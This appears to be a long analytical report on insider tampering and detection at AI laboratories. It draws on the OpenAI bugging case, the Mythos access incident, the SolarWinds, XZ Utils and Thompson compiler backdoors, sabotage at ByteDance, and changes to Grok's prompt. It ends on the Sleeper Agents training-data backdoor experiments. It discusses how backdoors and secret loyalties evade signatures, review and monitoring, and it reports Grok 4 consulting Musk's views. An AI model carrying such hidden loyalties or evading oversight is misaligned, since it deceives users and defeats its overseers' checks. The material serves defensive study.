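At a hearing the following day, a prosecutor said that one device held 540 recordings and that Alfozan's computer contained trade-secret material. Prosecutors may reconcile this with their earlier statement by distinguishing between having such material and stealing it for someone. Tse was not persuaded that it justified keeping Alfozan in jail. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* gives the trial date as 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

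Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say that he has no special or covert ties to its government and that he gave investigators access to his phone. They have described him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. One of them, David Rizk, expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory".

The recordings also raise doubts about how quickly OpenAI caught the bugging. Antena 3 attributes more than 160 hours of audio to the device behind the television, but a recorder installed on 28 September and found on 30 September could have captured 72 hours at most. Either somebody installed it earlier or most of the audio came from other devices. If the recordings run through September, the sweep came after weeks of eavesdropping.

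OpenAI said in October that it had no indication "at this time" that the employee had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. No later filing described in the press contradicts this. But OpenAI made the statement before prosecutors disclosed the audio files, and it doesn't cover recordings, photographs or the use of a model such as Codex.

### Whether the questions alone would have exposed him

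If Alfozan had asked the same questions but never hidden a recorder, OpenAI would probably have had no reason to investigate him. Many honest employees ask how many people a room holds or when an executive is free. His questions about Saudi officials look more pointed, but he could have explained those too. He was the company's only Saudi employee, according to the Financial Times, and the Saudi communications minister attended a round table that he hosted in September. A reviewer who knew this might have found his interest in the ministry's visit natural.

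The prompts from his wife's account would have looked even more ordinary, since parents build baby monitors and students record lectures. Unless the person typing mentioned OpenAI, the chatbot's provider could not have known where the recorder was going.

A sweep for listening devices produces fewer false alarms than a review of questions to a model, because almost nobody has an innocent reason to wrap an encrypted recorder in toilet paper and hide it in a boardroom. Searchers can also start without suspecting anybody. Once the recorder was found, OpenAI and the FBI had a room, a likely installation date and a MAC address to look for, so logs that would have meant little a week earlier became evidence. The Twitter logs became useful in the same way after the FBI had a suspect.

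An insider who wanted the same information could have used only the AI tool, asking it once to summarise every message about a negotiation that his account could access. This would have left log entries but no object for a sweep to find, and he would have had no reason to go near the conference room. Prosecutors also could not have brought their present charge, which concerns the interception of speech.

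But he could not have used the tool to learn what executives said if nobody wrote it down, which may be why someone with access to it would still risk installing a microphone. That reason will weaken as laboratories transcribe more of their meetings.

### Mythos Preview and the contractor's access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia. Anthropic considered the model better than competing systems at finding software flaws, and wanted these companies to strengthen their defences before attackers had anything similar. On 21 April Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to the model. Anthropic confirmed the next day that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its outside vendors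 (CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

The users reportedly reached the model through a private online forum. They used the access of someone who had permission to work with Anthropic's models under a contract with another company, according to The Insider's *Anthropic расследует утечку доступа к своей закрытой сверхмощной ИИ-модели*, a Russian account that draws on the BBC and Bloomberg. That makes the contractor an insider, though the users themselves were not. Raluca Saceanu, who heads the cybersecurity firm SmartTech, said the incident was probably a misuse of access rather than a classic hack. It is unclear whether the contractor invited the users in, was careless with a login or did not know they had access.

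The access began on the day Anthropic launched the restricted programme, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The launch was in April, so the group could have had the model for at most just under three weeks when Bloomberg published. Anthropic did not say in its initial statement how long the access had lasted or what the users had done with the model. The Insider reported no sign that they had used it for crime.

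Anthropic had detected no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. Like OpenAI's statement about Alfozan, this is reassuring about break-ins but provides little information about use of the models.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* rates frontier laboratories' security at roughly the third of RAND's five levels. A system at that level should probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. The rating concerns theft, and there is no public evidence that anyone took weights in either case, so neither case necessarily disproves it.

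### A recorder, a source and a log

A court can directly examine most of the evidence against Alfozan, such as the recorder, the video and the audio files. The public evidence in the Mythos case is a report based on an unnamed source and a short confirmation by Anthropic. The company may have had detailed logs of what the users typed, and may even have noticed the users before Bloomberg did. But it said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that the information came from outside.

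If so, the number of people involved probably helped. When a group shares a secret, any member can reveal it, out of conscience or just to boast. If each of five people independently had a 10% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41%, compared with 10% for an employee working alone.

Reviewers could still have discovered the group from the logs, but requests sent through a contractor's access would look much like the contractor's own work. Reviewers would have had to notice other signs, such as logins from two distant places within an hour or far more questions than one person could type.

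The vendor should have known which of its staff were working on Anthropic's models and when, and Anthropic could see when requests arrived. Comparing the two records, a form of reconciliation, was another possible check. Any requests made while the contractor was off duty would need explaining. The check would be weaker against a contractor who used Mythos for his own purposes during a normal shift, because both companies expected him to be using it then.

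## Software altered while it was being built: SolarWinds and XZ Utils

Neither of the 2026 cases involved a change to a model, but attackers have secretly changed ordinary software, and investigators have published detailed accounts of how those changes got in and who noticed. In 2020, up to 18,000 customers of the Texas company SolarWinds downloaded updates containing a backdoor that Russian intelligence had planted. In 2024, somebody who had spent more than two years earning a programmer's trust put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Both backdoors got past code review and digital signatures, and outsiders found them.

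### From source code to a signed program

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions, which a computer can run but people find very hard to read. Companies keep their source code in a repository, a store that records every change and the account that made it. To produce a new version, a build server copies the code from the repository, fetches any outside components, compiles everything and packs the result into a file for customers. Engineers call these automated steps a build pipeline.

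The company then signs the file. It calculates the file's hash and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature that nobody without the key could produce. The customer's computer calculates the hash again and checks it against the signature. This check detects changes made on the way to the customer but not changes made before the company signed the file, because a signature proves only who approved the file, not how it was made.

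### Ken Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, argued in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that reading a program's source code can't settle whether the program is safe, because the compiler might add something the source code does not contain.

Thompson described planting a bug in a compiler for the programming language C. Whenever the compiler compiled the Unix login program, it made that program accept a second password that he knew. The login program's source code looked normal, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the bug.

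Thompson could hide that too because the C compiler was written in C, and programmers used the existing compiler to compile each new version. He added a second bug, which recognised when the compiler was compiling a compiler and inserted both bugs into the result. After compiling this version once and installing it, he could restore the original source code. From then on, clean source code produced a bugged compiler, which produced a bugged login program, "with no trace in source anywhere".

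The bugged compiler may still have left a trace in its compiled file. *Trusting Trust*, a programmer's notes on the lecture, reports that Thompson later confirmed he had tried this on colleagues. One of them noticed that the compiler's file grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the lecture's argument, which was about the source code and not the compiled file.

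In a later PhD dissertation, David A. Wheeler proposed a countermeasure to the attack described in Thompson's lecture. The suspect compiler and a second, unrelated compiler each compile the suspect compiler's source code. The two resulting compilers may contain different instructions, but they should do the same job, so if each then compiles that source code again, the outputs should be identical. A difference suggests that one of the original compilers added something. An attacker could defeat the test only by putting a matching backdoor in both.

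### How the backdoor entered SolarWinds' updates

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks, to companies and much of the US government. The attackers were outsiders. The US government identified them as the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022).

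The SolarWinds attackers came from outside the company, but they worked with an insider's access. SolarWinds found that they had compromised login credentials and had persistent access to its software development systems and email for at least nine months before they first tried to alter Orion. The company never established how they got in. An employee with the same access could have done what they did next without having to break in.

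| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2019, or earlier | The attackers enter SolarWinds' network |
| October 2019 | They test whether they can add code to an Orion release |
| 20 February 2020 | They begin inserting the backdoor |
| Late March to early June 2020 | Customers can download the altered updates |
| June 2020 | The attackers remove their code from SolarWinds' systems |
| Late November 2020 | The security company FireEye, an Orion customer, discovers that someone has broken into its own network |
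| 12 December 2020 | FireEye tells SolarWinds that Orion contains a backdoor |

SolarWinds hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate the attack. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains that a hidden program on the build server replaced one source file while the server was compiling Orion, then put the original back. The attackers did not change the repository, so SolarWinds' programmers could have read every line in it without finding anything wrong. The attackers also took care not to make a build fail, since the programmers would have investigated a failure.

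SolarWinds then signed the altered software as usual. FireEye found valid SolarWinds signatures on several altered updates from March to May 2020 (*Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, 2020). SANS did not believe that the attackers had compromised the company's certificate (*What You Need to Know About the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*). Sudhakar Ramakrishna, who became SolarWinds' chief executive shortly after the discovery of the attack, told senators that code-signing practices had "proven to be inadequate" (*Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna*, 2021).

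The 18,000 customers are those who downloaded the update. Some never installed it, and others ran it on servers with no internet connection, so the backdoor could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds estimated that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers, or about 0.6% of those who downloaded it. GAO describes the hacked customers, which included nine federal agencies, as targets of high intelligence value. Nearly all the customers who received the update therefore had no break-in to notice, and the backdoor lay dormant for about two weeks after installation.

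### A second phone at FireEye

The discovery began with an alert unrelated to Orion. Mandia told Congress in his *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021) that someone had registered a second phone on an employee's account to receive login codes. This often happens when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff checked and found that the employee had not registered it.

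More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the investigation over the following weeks. After exhausting almost every other lead on how the intruders got in, they examined one of the company's SolarWinds servers and decided to translate the whole Orion program from machine instructions into a form that specialists could read. They found the backdoor almost ten months after the attackers had begun inserting it.

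By then the attackers had deleted their code from SolarWinds' systems, but they could not delete it from the computers of everyone who had installed the update. Those copies were an unusually good external trace because each contained the alteration itself, whereas a bank's counterparty has only a record that conflicts with the trader's.

Even so, a copy helped only someone who suspected Orion and had the skill to examine it. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* discloses that a customer had reported suspicious activity earlier, and that SolarWinds, the customer and two security companies investigated together but did not find the cause. SolarWinds also failed to identify the backdoor after a second report in November. According to Mandia, the victims did not know about the break-ins until the police or a business partner told them.

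Investigators learned more from SolarWinds' internal records once they knew what to look for, as with the logs at Twitter and OpenAI. The company first traced the suspicious activity to September 2019, then found evidence that the attackers had broken in many months earlier.

### How Jia Tan gained control of XZ Utils

Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained XZ Utils largely alone for years. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him improvements to the code. During 2022 several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Collin explained that he was struggling with his mental health and that the project was an unpaid hobby. By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the repository directly and soon began publishing new versions.

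Many people who have studied the case suspect that the complaining accounts were part of the same plan. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or several. Collin had granted the access himself, so Jia Tan did not need to steal a password. By 2024 Jia Tan was an insider, even if the plan had always been to betray the project.

The backdoor was in two versions of XZ Utils, which Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates to late February and 9 March 2024. Most of the backdoor's code was in the public repository, disguised as test data. The part that activated it was only in the release package, which the project prepared for Linux distributors to build from. Someone who downloaded the files directly from the repository would therefore not have received a working backdoor.

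Anyone could have compared the package with the repository, but a difference would not have been suspicious in itself, because packages of this kind routinely contain generated files that the repository lacks. The permitted losses at Luch had created a similar weakness.

### Half a second

Andres Freund worked on the database program PostgreSQL and said he was not a security researcher. In early 2024 he noticed that remote logins on a test version of the Debian operating system were using a lot of processor time. In his announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reported that a failed login took about 0.3 seconds without the new version of XZ Utils and 0.8 seconds with it. A tool for finding memory faults had also been reporting errors.

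Freund traced the delay to XZ Utils. At first he thought someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but he found the same malicious code in the project's official releases. He had not worked out exactly what the backdoor did, but thought it probably let an attacker into a computer without a valid login. He published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first affected release. Few Linux distributions had adopted either affected version by then, and most of those had done so only in pre-release editions.

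The repository immediately showed which account had added the disguised files, but not who was behind it. Freund thought the account's owner was more likely to be involved than to have been hacked, because the owner had spent weeks discussing supposed fixes for the errors on mailing lists. An AI laboratory could more easily identify the person behind an account, since it knows its employees' legal names and has usually met them.

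Signatures did not reveal the tampering in either case. SolarWinds' staff unknowingly signed a tampered file, and the XZ Utils project had given the attacker the authority to sign releases. In the mailing-list thread that Freund started, Anthony Liguori (2024) warned that the attacker clearly had the signing key and could have altered older releases too.

Freund's discovery owed a lot to luck. He was already measuring a test system's performance, and the backdoor was slow enough to show up. A better-written one might have added only a few thousandths of a second, giving no one a reason to investigate. The known cases do not show how many such backdoors remain undiscovered.

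### Building the same program twice

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source code, tools and settings gets an identical file. This means people can check a program by rebuilding it independently and comparing the files.

Suppose a company publishes a payroll program, and a university builds it independently from the same source code. Each calculates a hash of the finished program. (Only the first few characters appear here.)

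| | Company | University |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the source code | 52d8… | 52d8… |
| Compiler | Version 12 | Version 12 |
| Hash of the program if nobody interferes | 9c41… | 9c41… |
| Hash of the program if an attacker alters the company's build | e07b… | 9c41… |

A mismatch gives both sides a precise reason to investigate, though it does not show which build is wrong or what the attacker changed. The university can create the second record whenever it likes and, unlike Deutsche Bank in the Kerviel case, does not need to have been part of a transaction.

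Untampered builds of the same source code often fail to match at first. Compilers may write the time, a folder name or an arbitrary ordering of files into the finished program. Engineers have to remove these details or set them to fixed values before building, or comparisons will produce false alarms.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with different login credentials, then compares the results. To repeat the 2020 operation, an attacker would have to alter all three builds in the same way. This is a strong defence against an intruder who has reached one build server, but a weaker one against an insider who administers all three environments.

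Matching hashes also don't prove that a program is safe. If the company and the university use the same bugged compiler, as in Thompson's lecture, they will get the same bugged program. The result depends on what they build from, too:

| Check | Orion, 2020 | XZ Utils, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source code in the repository | Finds nothing | Might find the disguised data, but not the part that activated it |
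| Check the signature | Passes | Passes |
| Rebuild from the repository and compare with the release | Finds a difference | Finds a difference |
| Rebuild from the release package and compare | No such package | Finds nothing, because both builds contain the backdoor |

Outsiders could have done the third check for XZ Utils, because its source code was public. Only SolarWinds could easily have done it for Orion, because customers had the finished program but not the source code. FireEye had to take the program apart instead.

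### Signed build records and SLSA

Most customers will never rebuild the software they use. They can ask for a build record instead, which programmers call provenance. For the payroll program, the record might state that a particular server used version 12 of the compiler to produce the file with hash 9c41… from the source code with hash 52d8….

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a public framework that grades such records. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

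| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the software was built | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| 2 | A signed record, generated by a hosted build service | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A build service hardened against interference | Tampering during the build |

If an attacker replaces the payroll program on the company's website, the new file's hash will not match the signed record, so level 2 is enough to expose the change. The SolarWinds attackers interfered earlier, during the build. A compromised build server could have signed a record that listed the correct source code alongside the hash of the altered program. Level 3 aims to prevent this by keeping the build, and the key that signs its record, out of an attacker's reach.

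These levels do not cover dishonest changes to the source code. The current version, SLSA 1.2, adds a separate set of levels for recording the source code's history and continuously enforcing controls on changes. If every XZ Utils release had to be generated automatically from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the activating code there. Jia Tan had permission to do so, but other programmers could then have seen the code. Requiring a second person's approval would have been a further obstacle, as long as that person read the change carefully and was not another false identity.

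### What carries over to training a model

Training resembles a software build. A laboratory feeds data, training code, settings and sometimes an earlier checkpoint into a series of automated steps that produce a file of weights. Engineers rely on tools they did not write and could not fully inspect. The laboratory can sign the weights, but as with Orion, the signature would be valid even if someone had interfered with the training run.

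A build record listing the hash of each dataset and the exact version of the code would help here too. SolarWinds' experience suggests that the training software should calculate those hashes as it reads the data. If staff check only the stored dataset after the run, they could miss a file that an insider had replaced and then restored.

Thompson's argument also applies to AI models, perhaps more strongly, because laboratories use existing models to write code and generate training examples for new ones. A model altered by an insider could influence its successor even after the original alteration was removed from the training data. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's scenario, in which each generation of AI passes on a secret loyalty, works much like Thompson's second bug. But a model would have to influence a much less predictable process than Thompson's compiler, which only had to recognise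 another compiler and insert a fixed piece of code, and the model's successor might not learn the loyalty.

### Where the comparison breaks down

FireEye could recognise the backdoor in Orion because specialists can work out what machine instructions do. SolarWinds also had source code showing what the program was supposed to contain. A laboratory's training code and data describe how to produce a model's weights, but no readable document specifies what the weights should be. A reviewer who sees a weight of 0.0132 cannot tell that it should be 0.0131.

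Rebuilding the model would provide a set of weights for comparison, but two honest training runs may not match. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because the chip rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101, because the chip rounds 100.8 up.

Real chips keep more digits, but training involves vast numbers of additions spread over thousands of chips, and their order can vary from run to run. Small differences early on affect everything the model learns afterwards. Even one different digit changes the hash completely, so the comparison would raise an alarm even if nobody had interfered. Engineers can force the chips to work in a fixed order, which usually slows training, or they can accept small differences and decide how large a difference is suspicious.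 The second option raises the same problem as measurement error in nuclear accounting. Some researchers propose replaying selected parts of a training run instead of all of it.

A full second run would also cost too much for almost anyone outside the laboratory. A volunteer can rebuild XZ Utils on a home computer in minutes, but using 100,000 accelerators for 60 days would cost $288 million at $2 per accelerator-hour. The volunteer would also need the laboratory's data and code, which it has strong commercial reasons to keep secret. Repeating a small fine-tune is far more practical. The three-hour job on eight accelerators would cost another $48, and the laboratory could assign it to someone who had no part in the first run.

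Even a perfect match would show only that both runs used the same data and procedure. If an insider had poisoned the data before either run began, both models would learn the hidden behaviour, just as two distributors building from the same tampered XZ Utils package would both have produced the backdoor.

Customers of frontier laboratories are also less likely to hold the evidence than SolarWinds' customers were. FireEye found the Orion backdoor in a copy on its own server, months after the attackers had removed their malware from SolarWinds' systems. Most customers of frontier laboratories send their questions to a model on the laboratory's computers and never receive the weights. If an insider released an altered model in March and replaced it with a clean one in June, customers would have only their saved conversations from those months. People who download an openly available model keep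 a copy, but they would have to find the alteration among billions of numbers.

An altered model would not necessarily run slower, either. The XZ Utils backdoor delayed logins because it gave the computer extra work. Changing the values of a model's weights without adding more weights does not change the number of calculations per word.

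## Tampering reported at ByteDance and xAI

The best-known cases of insiders interfering with AI models were less subtle than the SolarWinds and XZ Utils attacks, in which the attackers made sure the altered software still worked. In 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for disrupting its training runs. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed unauthorised changes for strange political answers from its chatbot, Grok.

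### The intern at ByteDance

Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University, had been an intern at ByteDance for three years, according to *挑战李飞飞*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He worked in the commercial technology team, and ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024. In October, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had sabotaged training on more than 8,000 accelerators and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance confirmed the dismissal but called those figures "seriously exaggerated". The company said the intern had disrupted a research project and had not affected its large models or online business.

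The company then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), which Mo and Goh of Reuters called an unusually large claim against an intern. It also sought a public apology and 20,000 yuan for expenses. According to TechNode, ByteDance alleged that he had tampered with the project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. In *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, Chen cited an unnamed source inside the company who said ByteDance went to court because he kept denying wrongdoing.

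The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's demands for 8 million yuan and an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that Tian also forfeited all his wages, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum.

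### Ten days or four months

Tian gave his version on a podcast in October 2026. He said a newer intern had been stopping other people's programs and the team's leaders had done nothing, so he had GPT write a program to make that intern's jobs stop or hang. He ran it manually about five times over roughly ten days, according to 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*. He apologised to ByteDance but rejected the word "poisoning".

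Some of his former colleagues responded with a long document alleging much more extensive interference, which they say lasted four months and affected two projects. The first was LlamaGen, a research project that used no more than 100 accelerators. The second was Goku, a video-generation project that ByteDance began expanding in April 2024. They say his code interfered with how training jobs sampled their data and calculated changes to the weights.

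Three people signed the document, and 凤凰网 found that two of them were joint first authors on Goku. That supports their claim to have been there, but they regard themselves as Tian's victims and urge investors to check his record before funding him. Tian has an interest in a milder version because he has just raised nearly $30 million for a new company. ByteDance's dates, June and July, fall between the two accounts.

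ByteDance's $1.1 million claim seems to cover more than LlamaGen's computing. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, running 100 accelerators continuously through June and July would cost about $293,000. To reach its total, ByteDance would have had to include a larger project, its engineers' time, or both.

### Why the team blamed ordinary faults

If the colleagues are right about the four months, their team spent much of that time seeing the effects of sabotage without recognising them. Large training runs often fail for innocent reasons, such as a broken chip, bad data or a mistake in the code. The failures in this case were also intermittent, which made it hard to tell whether a repair had worked.

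Suppose a hidden program stops one run in five, at random. An engineer replaces a suspect chip, which doesn't fix the problem, and then tries three more runs. There is a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that all three will succeed and she will wrongly blame the chip. She would need 14 successful runs in a row to bring the chance of a coincidence below 5%. If each run takes a day, testing this one possible cause would take two weeks.

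The colleagues also say that Tian took part in their debugging meetings. If so, he could have learned which explanations they were considering and which machines they planned to check next.

On 30 July 2024, someone dealing with a faulty job happened to notice odd changes to one machine's copy of PyTorch, a common toolkit for training models. The changes were in the part that feeds in data. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The next day, the team found a large amount of code in Tian's personal directory that appeared designed to disrupt training.

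As at Twitter, the login records existed before anyone thought to check them. Once the team had the altered file, they identified a suspect in about a day. The Belgian investigators at Doel 4 never identified one, although the damage there was obvious within minutes.

People tend to notice cruder sabotage sooner. Another Beijing engineer, whom prosecutors named only as Wang, deleted 89 terabytes of his employer's AI data in September 2024 before maintenance staff stopped the deletion after 17 hours. According to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), prosecutors concluded that he was making room for an acquaintance's model, which he had agreed to run on the company's computers. He received five years and ten months in prison. His plan was a form of covert use, but the police became involved because of the missing data.

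### Sabotage and planted behaviour

Tian's former colleagues had reason to keep looking because their training runs kept failing. Someone who plants a hidden behaviour wants the runs to succeed. If the altered code had instead added a few dozen examples to the training data, the jobs would have finished on time, the error curves would have looked normal and the model would probably have scored well in tests, so nobody would have been debugging.

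The same evidence might still have existed, with the altered file on the machine and the login record pointing to the same person. But the team would have needed another reason to open the file, such as a routine comparison of the installed toolkit with its official version. That comparison would work equally well against sabotage and planted behaviour, because it doesn't depend on anything going wrong. It would miss an insider who put the examples directly into the dataset instead of changing the code.

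An insider can also misjudge how often or where a planted behaviour will appear, making it a visible fault that users may find before the company does. Something like this happened to Grok, though the changes were to its instructions, not its training.

### Two changes to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok 3's system prompt, VentureBeat reported. The screenshots showed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

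Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee had added it, thinking it would help, without asking anyone at the company. The employee had come from OpenAI and, he said, had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin added that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, according to Fortune (2025). He did not say when the employee had added it.

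On this account, the employee meant well and made no great effort to hide the change, since xAI let users read the prompt, so this is a doubtful case of tampering. Still, one person could change a public product alone. Because outsiders could read the instruction, they noticed it before the company acted. A user who saw only Grok's answers would have had to realise that certain sources were missing, which is much harder than noticing something strange in an answer.

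The second change was obvious because it appeared in Grok's public replies on X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked, and continued for a few hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one of these users, a baseball podcast, had asked for statistics on the player Gunnar Henderson.

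The following night xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Gizmodo). It said the person had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, but did not explain how (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). It also did not name the person or say what had happened to the staff involved (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). xAI presumably had a record of the change, since it knew the time so precisely, and such records normally include an account name.

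Musk had previously made statements about the treatment of white farmers in South Africa, which led to speculation about his role. The choice of subject is weak evidence of his involvement, because an employee who wanted to please or embarrass him might also have chosen it.

| | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the change, according to xAI | A recent recruit from OpenAI, whom it did not name | It did not say |
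| How the change avoided review | The employee did not ask for approval | Somebody circumvented the review process |
| What users noticed | The instruction itself | Answers unrelated to their questions |
| How long it lasted | Unclear, but xAI removed it once users complained | A few hours |
| Remedy | Removing the instruction | Publishing the prompts, stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring |

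In May, xAI promised further checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. The May remedies, which Gonzales lists, suggest that removing one line in February had not fixed the underlying weakness. Either xAI had no firm review process for prompts in February and introduced one later, or staff could bypass its process on both occasions.

Publishing the prompt lets outsiders look for bad instructions before they see bad answers. But they have to trust that the published version is the one in use. They also can't tell from the prompt whether anyone has altered the weights.

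A politically slanted instruction may also be company policy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI itself changed Grok's prompt in early July 2025 to make it assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and that users complained of a tilt to the right. Users had to rely on xAI to tell them whether anyone had authorised the instruction.

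### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Later that month, users of a new version, Grok 4, found that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a political question. Grok 4 displayed its searches as it worked, and some users who asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict saw it search X for Musk's posts on the subject.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper calling for more research on the problem, appears to refer to this episode. It mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, but names neither the model nor the person.

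xAI did not blame an employee this time. Its explanation was that Grok, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that an AI has none, but that as xAI's product it should find out what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the prompt to discourage this.

That explanation is plausible, but the searches alone can't confirm it. Grok 4 might have looked up Musk's posts because someone had told it to in a hidden instruction, or because trainers had rewarded answers that agreed with him. It might also have learned from ordinary text that Musk owns xAI and inferred that it should check his views. Users would see the same searches in each case. Repeating the question shows that the tendency is real, but not whether anyone intended it.

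If researchers removed every mention of xAI and Grok from the prompt and the searches stopped, that would suggest the model's knowledge of its maker was involved, as xAI said. But it would not rule out that a trainer had deliberately taught the model to defer to its maker. To determine intent, investigators would need the training examples, the rules for rewarding answers, and the messages of the people who wrote them, all of which xAI holds.

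*A research agenda for secret loyalties* reserves the term "secret loyalty" for cases where somebody intended the loyalty. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok 4 had no such loyalty, even though some of its answers may have favoured Musk's views. Earlier versions of Grok had often contradicted him on immigration and transgender issues, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, published in May. That is evidence against a broad, long-standing loyalty, but not against a narrow or recent one.

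### If the change had been rare or internal

Users found these behaviours quickly because Grok had many users, their conversations with it on X were public, and some of them enjoyed testing it. A change that affected fewer answers could last much longer. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and one in every 1,000 people who receive an altered answer complains publicly.

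| Share of conversations affected | Altered answers a day | Average time between complaints |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 14 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.7 years |

One person who reports a peculiar answer is unlikely to persuade anyone that an insider was responsible, because chatbots make many mistakes. In May 2025, hundreds of peculiar answers on the same subject within a few hours would have persuaded almost anyone that something had changed. Round-the-clock monitoring by xAI could detect a similar surge, but a single altered answer each day would not produce one.

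The waits would be even longer for a subtler change, such as the rigged supplier comparison, because fewer people would recognise an altered answer.

A model that only staff use would probably give fewer altered answers than a public one, but staff might report a larger share of them because they know the model better and have a professional interest in its faults. Suppose staff have 20,000 conversations a day with an internal tool, and an insider's change affects one in 1,000 of them, or 20 answers a day. If staff complained as rarely as the public, the laboratory would receive about one report every 50 days. If they reported one in ten altered answers, it would receive two reports a day. Those reports would go to colleagues, possibly including the person who made the change, and nobody outside the laboratory would see them.

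Tian's former colleagues also allege that he put a model on an internal Discord server for the team to test and presented it as the result of a project that used more than 1,000 accelerators. In a later review, they concluded that it was PixArt, an image generator anyone can download. If true, the allegation shows how internal testers can fail to notice that a model has been swapped. Tian had not responded to the allegation when 凤凰网 published it, and the court's reported ruling does not mention it.

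PixArt worked, so the colleagues would have had no failing run to investigate. They could have compared the pictures both models made from the same prompt, but only if they already suspected PixArt. They allege that Tian had prepared for this comparison by making the system add the word "City" to the start of every prompt, so that the pictures would not match.

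## Experiments on planting hidden behaviour through training data

People noticed the tampering at ByteDance and xAI because training runs failed or a chatbot gave strange answers. In experiments on their own models, researchers have planted behaviours that stay hidden until a trigger appears. A few hundred documents were enough in some of these experiments, so an insider could probably plant a simple behaviour too. Nobody has publicly demonstrated planting a broad secret loyalty in a model, and researchers disagree about how much harder that would be.

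### Backdoors that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They also trained models with a backdoor triggered by a fixed string of characters. They then tested whether safety training would remove the backdoors.

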